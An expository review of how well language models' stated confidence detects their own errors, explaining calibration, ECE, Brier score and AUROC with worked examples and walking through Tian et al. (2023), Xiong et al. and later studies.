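# Verbalised confidence as a detector of language-model errors, from Tian et al. (2023) onward

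## What it takes for a stated confidence to reveal an error

Verbalised confidence is the probability, in digits or words, that a language model gives when asked how likely its own answer is to be right. For example, a user might ask a chatbot what year the Suez Canal opened and how confident it is from 0 to 100, and the chatbot might reply "1869" and "80%". If that number carries information, the user can use it to decide whether to accept the date, look it up or ask someone who knows. Developers want to automate such decisions at scale. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions sending hard questions to a stronger model, declining to answer and asking for human review.

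How accurate a stated confidence must be depends on how it is used. Suppose looking up a date takes five minutes and a wrong date takes an hour to fix. Checking then saves time on average whenever the chance of an error is above 5/60, or about 8%, so it is worth checking an answer stated at 80% confidence but not one at 95%. This reasoning treats the stated confidence as the actual probability of being correct, so it fails if a third of the answers marked 95% are wrong. An editor with a thousand model-written answers and time to check only a hundred can use confidence differently, by reading the hundred answers with the lowest confidence. It doesn't matter whether those are marked 40% or 90%, as long as the errors are concentrated among them.

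The user with the cost calculation needs calibration, which means that confidence matches accuracy, so that 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The editor is trying to detect errors and needs discrimination, which means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

### Where the numbers come from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one:

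$$P(\text{token } k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A language model generates text by repeatedly drawing a token from its probability distribution over possible next tokens and appending it to the text. The token probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so the probability of "B" can be used directly as the confidence in that answer. On an open question, the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the capital of France, where a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. The probability is spread over all these wordings, so a low probability for one of them need not mean that the model is uncertain about the city.

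Pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a network learns to predict the next token of existing text, tends to make these probabilities match how often the answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that this happens because pretraining leaves few easy ways to lower the training loss. If a model puts 70% on its top answer across some group of questions but is right on only 60% of them, moving a little probability away from those answers would be one such way. In their tests, base models (those with pretraining only) were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers measured confidence by sampling many answers and grouping those with the same meaning.

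Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then turns the text predictor into an assistant. People compare pairs of answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. That objective does not require the probabilities to match anything. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after instruction tuning, the post-training that usually includes RLHF, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on average. Expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy defined below, rose by 13.1 points. The worst case was Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. In its normal chat format, it was nine points more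 accurate than its base version, but its calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two possible causes from earlier work. Reward models may give higher scores to confident responses whether or not they are right, and training towards one preferred answer may lower the probability of the alternatives. Their own comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the supervised fine-tuning that usually comes before it, so they can attribute the problem only to post-training as a whole.

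A verbalised confidence, such as "80%", is text that the model generates token by token, like the rest of its reply. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that for RLHF-trained models it was often better calibrated than the token probability. Asking for it adds only a few tokens to the reply and works through any chat interface.

Token probabilities take just as little compute to obtain, but fewer and fewer developers have access to them. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tabulates this access for closed models released up to March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens per step, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered it for Claude.

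Self-consistency is the other option open to an outsider. The user asks the same question *K* times, lets the random draws produce different replies, and takes the share that agree with the most common answer â:

$$\text{SC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

Self-consistency needs no special access, but it multiplies the computation by *K*. The increase is greatest for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, allowed up to 60,000 tokens for each sample. Self-consistency scores are also coarse, since two samples can give only 50% or 100%, and a single sample always gives 100%.

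### Measuring calibration and discrimination

For *n* answers, *p*ᵢ is the stated confidence in answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The crudest check subtracts accuracy from mean confidence, and a positive result indicates overconfidence. But a model whose confidence is far too high on half its answers and far too low on the other half can pass this check, because the errors cancel.

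Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against such cancelling by sorting the answers into *M* groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averaging the absolute gap over the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m*, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence inside it. Zero is perfect. The result depends on where the analyst draws the bin edges, which is one reason why ffrench-Constant and colleagues prefer the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

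$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are also better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875 on average, which is a useful baseline. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so a poor score alone does not show which one is at fault.

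AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates discrimination. It is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. With *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

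An AUROC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes the equivalent construction that gives the measure its name. As a threshold moves from high confidence to low, the share of right answers above it is plotted against the share of wrong answers above it, and the AUROC is the area under that curve.

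AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a user has to pick one. The curve of selective accuracy against coverage reflects that choice more closely. It shows how accurate the remaining answers are (selective accuracy) and what share of answers remains (coverage) as the least confident ones are discarded. Accuracy rises as coverage shrinks if the detector is good, and stays at the model's overall level if the detector is useless. The curve also shows how much of the work a machine can take over while accuracy stays above a set target, which is the figure *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) uses for automated marking.

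### Ten answers from two models

Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives every answer a confidence of 70%. Model B gives 95% to six of its right answers and 90% to the seventh. It gives its three wrong answers 90%, 85% and 85%.

Model A is perfectly calibrated. All ten answers fall into one bin with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is zero. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. Every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5.

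Model B looks much worse calibrated than A, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Its mean confidence is 92% and its accuracy is 70%. With bins ten points wide, and 90% counted in the top bin, that bin holds eight answers with mean confidence 0.9375 and accuracy 0.875. The bin below holds the other two answers, both wrong, at 0.85. The ECE is therefore 0.8 × 0.0625 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.22. Giving every distinct percentage its own bin raises it to 0.28, so the score depends heavily on where the bin edges fall. The Brier score is 0.228, slightly worse than A's. B gives the right answer higher confidence in 20 of the 21 possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer and ties on the other, so its AUROC is 20.5/21, or about 0.98.

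| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence (accuracy is 70%) | 70% | 92% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.22 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.228 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Accuracy on the eight most confident answers | 70% on average, since all tie | 87.5% |
| Accuracy on the six most confident answers | 70% on average, since all tie | 100% |

A user who flags every answer below 90% catches two of B's three errors and raises no false alarms. Raising the threshold to 95% also catches the third error but flags one correct answer. With model A, any threshold flags either all ten answers or none. So a model's stated confidence can be badly calibrated and still detect its errors well, while even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee that it detects any. However, nobody would guess the right threshold for B from the numbers alone. A user who took them at face value would see nothing under 85% and probably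 accept every answer.

An identity from weather forecasting explains how model A can have a better Brier score than model B. The score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is squared calibration error, and resolution measures how much accuracy varies between confidence levels. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both models. Model A has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score is also 0.21. With each stated value as its own group, B's score is 0.178 − 0.160 + 0.210 = 0.228, which is worse because its large calibration error outweighs its large resolution.

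The same thing happens with real models. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared confidence signals from small Qwen2.5 models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. After calibration, verbalised confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among sampled answers, so it looks better on ECE alone. But agreement had twice the resolution (0.064 against 0.032) and a better Brier score. Verbalised confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the overall accuracy, much as Model A's does.

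### What a correction can repair

Model B's miscalibration is easy to correct once someone has noticed it. Replacing each stated confidence with the actual accuracy at that level (95% with 100%, 90% with 50% and 85% with 0%) lowers the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.05 on these ten answers. The AUROC stays at 0.98 because the order of the answers doesn't change. Model A states only one value, 70%, and no other single value would score better.

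A strictly increasing correction to stated confidence leaves AUROC and the whole curve of accuracy against coverage unchanged, as Dey, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026). In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), a two-parameter correction cut the calibration error of four models that had no special training by factors of 5 to 11, and no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.003.

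Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, provide the clearest case with verbalised confidence. They took 23,391 answers to olympiad mathematics problems from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model whose stated confidence averaged 79% against an accuracy of 52%. They then fitted a correction that could merge neighbouring confidence levels but never reverse their order, and tested it on problems not used in the fitting. ECE fell from 0.278 to 0.008, while AUROC went from 0.721 to 0.720. Before the correction, a 70% confidence threshold kept three quarters of the answers, at 59% accuracy; afterwards it kept 14% of them, at 91% accuracy. The threshold had become much stricter, but the ranking of answers was nearly the same, so the model's confidence was barely any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

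Correcting a bias in stated confidence requires grading a batch of answers to measure the bias, and the correction works on later answers only if their bias is similar. Jiang and colleagues found an expected calibration error of about 0.10 on their easiest tier of problems and between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five hardest tiers, so a correction learned on easy problems would leave stated confidence far too high on hard ones.

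If a model's confidence does not rank right answers above wrong ones, no such correction can repair it. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the exercise with Google's Gemma 4 31B, the correction again reduced ECE, to 0.008 on biology questions and 0.001 on mathematics. But AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance level, only moved from 0.537 to 0.540 on biology and from 0.440 to 0.530 on mathematics. The original mathematics score meant that wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. Dey and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model gives every answer 80% confidence, 80% of the answers are right, and the rest all confuse minutes with hours. A reader could find every error by checking the units, but no adjustment of the 80% would reveal any of them.

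## Tian et al. (2023): asking the model for a number

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to get a language model to express calibrated confidence in words, and they expected this to require training. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, they measured what percentage of each type of addition and subtraction question the 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 examples to write that percentage after its answer.

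The skill carried over unevenly to new kinds of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime below 208, the stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the token probability's 0.374. On multiplication and division it scored 0.155, worse than the token probability (0.104) and no better than giving the same number every time (0.153). The training labels also limited what the model could learn about its own mistakes. Every question of the same type got the same confidence label, so "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 fails most two-digit multiplications. A model can fit such labels by learning which types of question are hard, without detecting that a particular answer is wrong.

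Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and measured the probability it gave to "(A)". This method, called P(True), needs access to token probabilities because the model never writes a number. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, the largest model (52 billion parameters) gave reasonably calibrated values, and the answers it rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers in general. The examples mostly improved calibration and improved AUROC much less. Kadavath and colleagues also tried training a model to write its chance of answering a question correctly, in steps of 10%. Early experiments showed no major gains on unfamiliar tasks,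 so they replaced written numbers with an extra numerical output on the network.

Both groups worked mainly with models that had not gone through RLHF. In a side experiment, Kadavath and colleagues found that an RLHF-trained assistant looked very badly calibrated, but that dividing its token scores by 2.5 before the softmax, which flattens the distribution, largely fixed this on three tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) then showed that post-training had also worsened GPT-4's calibration. On part of the MMLU exam, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched how often those options were right, but the post-trained model's probabilities did not.

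OpenAI's comparison covered post-training as a whole, so it doesn't show that RLHF in particular caused the loss of calibration, as people often assume. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) tested the stages separately and found that instruction tuning damaged calibration significantly, while RLHF added little further damage. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to a further incentive in benchmarks, most of which give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Developers who tune for benchmark scores therefore end up rewarding confident guesses.

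### The experiment

By the middle of 2023, the assistants people used had unreliable token probabilities, and many didn't reveal them. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such models could write down a more reliable confidence number without extra training. The models were GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT), GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 1 and Claude 2, and Llama-2-70B-Chat, whose weights Meta had released.

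The researchers took questions from three datasets. They sampled 1,000 from TriviaQA, which has general-knowledge questions by trivia enthusiasts, and 1,000 from SciQ, which has science exam questions. They also used all 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which can lead a model to repeat a popular falsehood. For example, when asked for the surname of an American guitarist called Elvis whose father was an actor, GPT-4 answered Presley instead of Perkins.

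The models answered in free text, so grading required deciding whether, for example, "JFK" matches "John F. Kennedy". Tian and colleagues gave another language model the question, the reference answer and the new answer, and had it judge whether the two answers meant the same. GPT-4 graded TriviaQA because GPT-3.5's grades differed too often from a human grader's on that dataset, and GPT-3.5 graded the other two datasets. Grading mistakes make any confidence measure look worse than it is, because high confidence in a correct answer counts against the measure when the grader rejects that answer.

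Tian et al. wanted to compare each model's written confidence with its token probabilities, but most of the five models did not expose these. They instead estimated the probabilities from agreement among ten samples (self-consistency with *K* = 10). Doubling the number of samples for GPT-3.5 brought no meaningful improvement.

The sampling settings also complicate the comparison for the two Claude models. Tian and colleagues kept Anthropic's default, which samples only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. A token with a probability of 75% is therefore chosen every time, so agreement among Claude's samples overstates the token's probability.

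As a second baseline, Tian et al. adapted P(True) for GPT-3.5 by sampling the model's true-or-false answers. This baseline had a higher calibration error than ten-sample agreement on all three datasets.

Each method received four scores. One was the raw ECE. Two more were the ECE and the Brier score after temperature scaling, a correction with a single parameter β. For an answer that is either right or wrong, the correction turns a confidence *p* into

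$$\tilde{p} = \frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

With β = 0.5, for example, 90% becomes 75% and 60% becomes 55%. The researchers fitted β on a fifth of the questions, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five splits. Like the order-preserving corrections described earlier, this rescaling cannot improve error detection. The fourth score, labelled AUC, was the area under the curve of selective accuracy against coverage.

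### The prompts

In the simplest prompt, Tian and colleagues asked the model for only its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was right, with no explanation. They called this a one-stage prompt because the model gives the answer and the number in the same reply.

In one variant, the model had to give two or four guesses, each with a probability. The guess with the highest probability counted as the model's answer, and that probability as its confidence. The prompt didn't require the probabilities to add up to 100% or less.

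In the two-stage prompts, the model first gave only its guess or guesses, and a second message asked how likely each was to be right. In the chain-of-thought version, the model explained its thinking step by step before it guessed, and this explanation was still in the conversation when the second message asked for a probability.

The last kind of prompt replaced numbers with phrases. The model chose from a list that ran from "Almost certain" down to "Almost no chance", and the researchers converted its choice into a probability in one of two ways. The first used what people mean by each phrase, taken from the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, an online survey of 123 people, mainly undergraduates. The second used how often the model's answers marked with each phrase were right on graded questions, so if 60% of answers marked "Likely" were right, "Likely" became 60%.

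### What happened to calibration

GPT-3.5 went through the full set of prompts. Its raw calibration errors were as follows.

| How the confidence was obtained | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| One guess, number in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses, numbers in the same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses, numbers in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
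| One guess, number in a second reply | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Two guesses, numbers in a second reply | 0.047 | 0.169 | 0.395 |
| Four guesses, numbers in a second reply | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| Chain of thought, number in a second reply | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrase, with survey values | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, with values from graded answers | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

On TriviaQA, the simplest prompt halved the error, from 0.140 to 0.068, and asking for several guesses lowered it to about 0.05. On SciQ, asking for one guess barely reduced the error (0.256 to 0.234), but asking for four cut it by three quarters. On TruthfulQA, the error stayed high for every prompt that didn't use graded answers; the lowest was 0.203.

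The other four models mostly followed the same pattern. With one guess, the written number had a lower ECE than ten-sample agreement in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were Claude 1 on SciQ and TruthfulQA, and Claude 2 on SciQ. With four guesses, it had a lower ECE in 14 of 15, and the one exception was Claude 1 on TriviaQA, where its ECE was 0.001 higher. The lowest ECE with one guess was 0.024, for GPT-4 on TriviaQA. The abstract's claim that verbalised confidence is typically better calibrated and often halves the error is therefore fair.

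The result depends on the wording, however. Moving the request for a probability into a second message nearly doubled GPT-3.5's one-guess error on TriviaQA, from 0.068 to 0.131. That is hardly better than sampling, and on SciQ the two-stage version was clearly worse than sampling (0.340 against 0.256). If Tian and colleagues had tried only that prompt, they would probably have reported that asking for a number doesn't work. They list the effect among their open problems and don't explain it.

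No version of chain of thought helped consistently. Reasoning before the guess lowered the error a little compared with the plain two-stage prompt, but the one-stage prompt with no reasoning did better on every dataset. The researchers also tried reasoning in a one-stage prompt, and reasoning just before the number instead of before the guess. These results apply to the ordinary, short chain of thought of 2023. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) later found clear gains in models trained to reason at length.

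Phrases did about as well as numbers, which surprised Tian and colleagues because language models had a long history of trouble with numbers. The low errors in the table's last row need some care, because that method's values were set using graded answers to most of the questions. For Llama-2, replacing the survey's values with values from graded answers matched the phrases to more accurate percentages, but the phrases still sorted good answers from bad about as poorly as before. On TruthfulQA, the change cut the error from 0.376 to 0.047 but raised the area under the selective-accuracy curve only from 0.407 to 0.435. On SciQ, it cut the error from 0.071 to 0.019, while the area fell slightly, from 0.603 to 0.590.

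### Why several guesses might help

Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for alternatives from psychology. Experiments since the 1980s had found that people become less overconfident when they consider how they might be wrong, which psychologists call "considering the opposite". Kadavath and colleagues had already tried something similar with language models. They improved P(True) on short questions by listing five sampled answers in the prompt, as "brainstormed ideas", before asking about one of them. They saw less benefit on long answers such as computer programs.

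Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, argue that a model shown one answer alone tends to accept it if the model has little knowledge of the topic. It might give 60% to the claim that a certain actor was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to 1990. They tested this on 1,000 TriviaQA questions by having Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, rate up to ten rival answers to each question one at a time, then adding up the ratings. A consistent model's ratings would total no more than 100%, but the total often exceeded that, and its mean and median were both higher on the questions the model got wrong. A prompt that asks for several guesses at once puts the rival answers side by side, which makes giving 60% to each harder to justify.

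Another possible explanation is that a model asked to spread probability over four guesses will usually put less on the first one. For an overconfident model, any such reduction lowers the ECE, even if the model hasn't compared the guesses. GPT-3.5's results on SciQ fit this explanation quite well. Its ECE before temperature scaling fell from 0.234 with one guess to 0.065 with four, but temperature scaling alone lowered the one-guess ECE to 0.084. The selective-accuracy area rose only from 0.744 to 0.763. GPT-4's area on SciQ fell from 0.843 to 0.815, while its ECE fell from 0.201 to 0.056.

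Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, repeated the comparison on newer models, which they let reason before answering. They reported AUROC and accuracy separately, which makes the two explanations easier to tell apart. On three multiple-choice exams, asking GPT-4.1 for two guesses instead of one cut its ECE from 0.263 to 0.178. It also improved the ranking of answers, raising AUROC from 0.648 to 0.734 with accuracy nearly unchanged. The small Qwen3-4B became better calibrated too, but its AUROC stayed at about 0.66. On open questions, DeepSeek-V3's ECE fell from 0.285 to 0.242, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.712 to 0.671, and its accuracy dropped by 2.5 points. In these tests, a second guess always reduced overconfidence but improved the ranking of answers only for some models and tasks.

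Wang and colleagues got better results by asking for every plausible answer, with probabilities that had to sum to one. GPT-4.1's ECE on the exams fell to 0.136 and its AUROC rose to 0.760. Without the sum requirement, the ECE was 0.223 and the AUROC was 0.680. When they then divided those probabilities by their total, the ECE improved to 0.109 and the AUROC to 0.750. On the exams at least, much of the benefit seems to come from comparing the first guess's probability with those of the other answers, which simple arithmetic can do after the model has replied. On open questions, the same arithmetic lowered the AUROC.

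### The same tables as a test of error detection

Tian and colleagues begin by arguing that well-calibrated confidence helps people detect errors, because the least confident predictions are the most likely to be wrong and a person can skip or override them. This doesn't follow, as the earlier example of a model that always says 70% showed. They know that ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so they also report the area under the selective-accuracy curve. Their abstract mentions only calibration, however, and the results are much less favourable when measured by area. This table compares ten-sample agreement (first number) with the simplest one-guess prompt (second number).

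| Area under selective accuracy | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.869 → 0.879 | 0.752 → 0.744 | 0.418 → 0.545 |
| GPT-4 | 0.950 → 0.937 | 0.820 → 0.843 | 0.462 → 0.622 |
| Claude 1 | 0.915 → 0.839 | 0.786 → 0.663 | 0.418 → 0.411 |
| Claude 2 | 0.882 → 0.903 | 0.762 → 0.776 | 0.319 → 0.573 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.865 → 0.793 | 0.707 → 0.648 | 0.407 → 0.502 |

The written number improved calibration in 12 of the 15 cases but raised the area in only 8. In five cases, calibration improved while the area fell. The clearest example is Llama-2 on TriviaQA, where ECE improved from 0.151 to 0.071 but the area fell by 0.072. On TriviaQA and SciQ together, the area rose in four cases and fell in six. For GPT-3.5, the model in the paper's opening figure, the area barely changed on either dataset.

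On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the written number raised the area for every model except Claude 1, by as much as 0.254 for Claude 2. A likely reason is that sampling is bad at detecting popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a common falsehood will repeat it in all ten samples, so the agreement looks like certainty, but its written number can still be low. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both chose noticeably less confident phrases on TruthfulQA than on the other two datasets, so their wording did differ for trick questions as a group. That would help someone checking a mix of trivia and trick questions, though it doesn't show which trick questions the model got wrong.

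### What the area leaves unclear

These areas are weaker evidence about error detection than an AUROC would be, because they also depend on how many questions the model gets right. With a useless detector the curve is flat, so the area is simply the overall accuracy *a*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, give the curve for a perfect ranking. Accuracy is 1 until the right answers run out at coverage *a*, and *a*/*c* at any larger coverage *c*. The area under that curve is

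$$a + \int_a^1 \frac{a}{c}\,dc = a\,(1 - \ln a)$$

A model that is right 60% of the time therefore scores about 0.60 if its confidence ranks answers at random and 0.91 if it ranks them perfectly. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the corresponding scores are 0.80 and 0.98. An area of 0.869, GPT-3.5's figure for sampling on TriviaQA, would mean an excellent detector in the 60% model and a mediocre one in the 80% model. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) notes that subtracting the ideal area doesn't fully remove this dependence on overall accuracy. AUROC avoids it, but can rank two methods differently from the selective-accuracy area, so neither measure can replace the other.

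The methods scored different answers, so a larger area may reflect higher accuracy rather than a better ranking. Ten-sample agreement used the most common of ten replies, the one-guess prompt used a single reply to a different instruction, and the prompts with several guesses used whichever guess the model rated highest. Accuracy may differ between these, and the result tables don't report it. A majority vote is often more accurate than a single reply, so some of the fall for Claude 1 and Llama-2 on TriviaQA could reflect worse answers rather than worse confidence. Similarly, some of the gains on TruthfulQA could reflect better answers. Differences of 0.01, like those for GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA and SciQ, are too small to support any conclusion about ranking.

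The Brier scores offer a partial check, because temperature scaling has already removed much of their miscalibration. On TriviaQA, the one-guess prompt made the score worse for four of the five models. Claude 1 went from 0.117 to 0.160 and Llama-2 from 0.156 to 0.186. On TruthfulQA, the score improved for all five. The Brier score also varies with accuracy, so it isn't conclusive, but like the areas, it favours sampling on ordinary trivia and the written number on common misconceptions. Kim and Kang (2026) found in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that, even with the answers held fixed, which method does better can depend on the prompt used when reading the token probability.

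Together, the tables support the claim that in 2023 a well-chosen prompt could get a better-calibrated number from most of these assistants than ten samples could, with about a tenth of the replies. This is useful for error detection too, if a method ranks answers about as well as sampling but needs far fewer replies. The tables don't show that the written number was generally better at picking out wrong answers, and for Claude 1 and Llama-2 it may well have been worse.

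Tian and colleagues asked only questions with short answers, nearly all of which tested factual recall, so they leave open whether the method would work for arithmetic, harder reasoning or long texts. They could not say why GPT-4 and Claude 2 stated their confidence better than Claude 1 and Llama-2, because the companies had published too little about how they trained the closed models.

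## 2023 and 2024: harder questions expose weak error detection

Most of Tian and colleagues' questions need only a short answer from memory. In June 2023, a few weeks later, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, tested stated confidence on questions that mostly require reasoning. They used ECE to measure calibration and AUROC to measure error detection, which they call failure prediction. The final version of the paper appeared in 2024. Newer models have since replaced all five that they tested, so the results describe the assistants of 2023.

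The models were OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Vicuna 13B, a small model fine-tuned from Meta's original LLaMA. The eight datasets covered arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP), dates, object counting, commonsense questions with unstated reasoning steps (StrategyQA), sports, professional law and business ethics.

In their simplest prompt, Xiong and colleagues asked for an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, with no explanation. In one example, the question is how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs two bolts of blue and half as much white, and the model answers "3, 85%". Nearly all the stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five. The researchers suggest that the models were imitating how people write about confidence. Telling GPT-3.5 that it was "a cautious GPT" instead of "a confident GPT" hardly changed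 its stated confidence.

These are the averages over the eight datasets with the simplest prompt.

| Model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.520 | 0.513 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.461 | 0.525 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.436 | 0.564 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.377 | 0.551 |
| GPT-4 | 0.180 | 0.627 |

From GPT-3 to GPT-4, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell by about two thirds. AUROC rose much less, and GPT-4's 0.627 is only a quarter of the way from guessing (0.5) to a perfect ranking (1). Much of the improvement in ECE does not require better judgement of individual answers, because a model that states about 90% confidence in every answer becomes better calibrated by getting more questions right.

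GPT-4's average also hides a wide range. Its AUROC was 0.810 on GSM8K, 0.609 on professional law and 0.520 on counting objects.

### GPT-4 at 100% on every answer

The GSM8K result changed when GPT-4 reasoned step by step before answering. It got 93.6% of the problems right and gave every answer a confidence of 100%. Its ECE was therefore 1 − 0.936 = 0.064, which looks excellent, but its AUROC was 0.5 because identical confidence scores can't help distinguish the roughly 64 errors per thousand answers from the correct answers.

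With the simplest prompt, GPT-4's ECE on the same dataset was 0.310. Reasoning therefore cut the calibration error by four fifths, but it also made stated confidence useless for detecting errors, which it had previously done fairly well. Users were still better off with the reasoning because it left far fewer errors, though they needed another way to find those that remained.

GPT-3.5 showed a milder version of the same effect. Chain of thought raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10, but its AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, its average stated confidence fell only from about 94% to about 90%, so ECE improved mainly because accuracy rose.

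Xiong and colleagues tried three other prompts:

- The multi-step prompt asked for a confidence in each step of the reasoning and multiplied them, so five steps at 95% each give 77%.
- Self-probing showed the model its answer in a fresh chat and asked how likely it was to be right.
- The top-K prompt, taken from Tian and colleagues, asked for several guesses with a probability for each.

No prompt was best everywhere. Self-probing gave the most consistent improvement for GPT-4, and top-K did best for GPT-3.5.

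Xiong and colleagues attribute the lower ECE of the chain-of-thought, multi-step and top-K prompts largely to higher accuracy. That explanation fits chain of thought but not top-K. On professional law, top-K cut GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.443 to 0.167 even though accuracy fell from 45.5% to 42.2%, so it must have lowered the model's stated confidence. Top-K also made that confidence somewhat better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, raising AUROC from 0.505 to 0.589 on law and from 0.552 to 0.733 on business ethics.

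### Five samples instead of one

Repeated sampling detected errors much better. Xiong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 reason through each question five times and measured self-consistency. The table compares the AUROC of this measure with that of the confidence stated in a single chain-of-thought reply.

| GPT-3.5 | Stated confidence, one reply | Agreement among five replies |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.548 | 0.927 |
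| Business ethics | 0.560 | 0.790 |
| Professional law | 0.522 | 0.656 |
| Date Understanding | 0.574 | 0.668 |
| StrategyQA | 0.598 | 0.608 |

Sampling produced a very large gain on GSM8K but helped very little on StrategyQA, probably because of the kind of answer each requires. GSM8K answers are numbers. Correct working leads to the same number each time, while different mistakes usually lead to different numbers. StrategyQA answers are yes or no, so two faulty arguments can easily agree.

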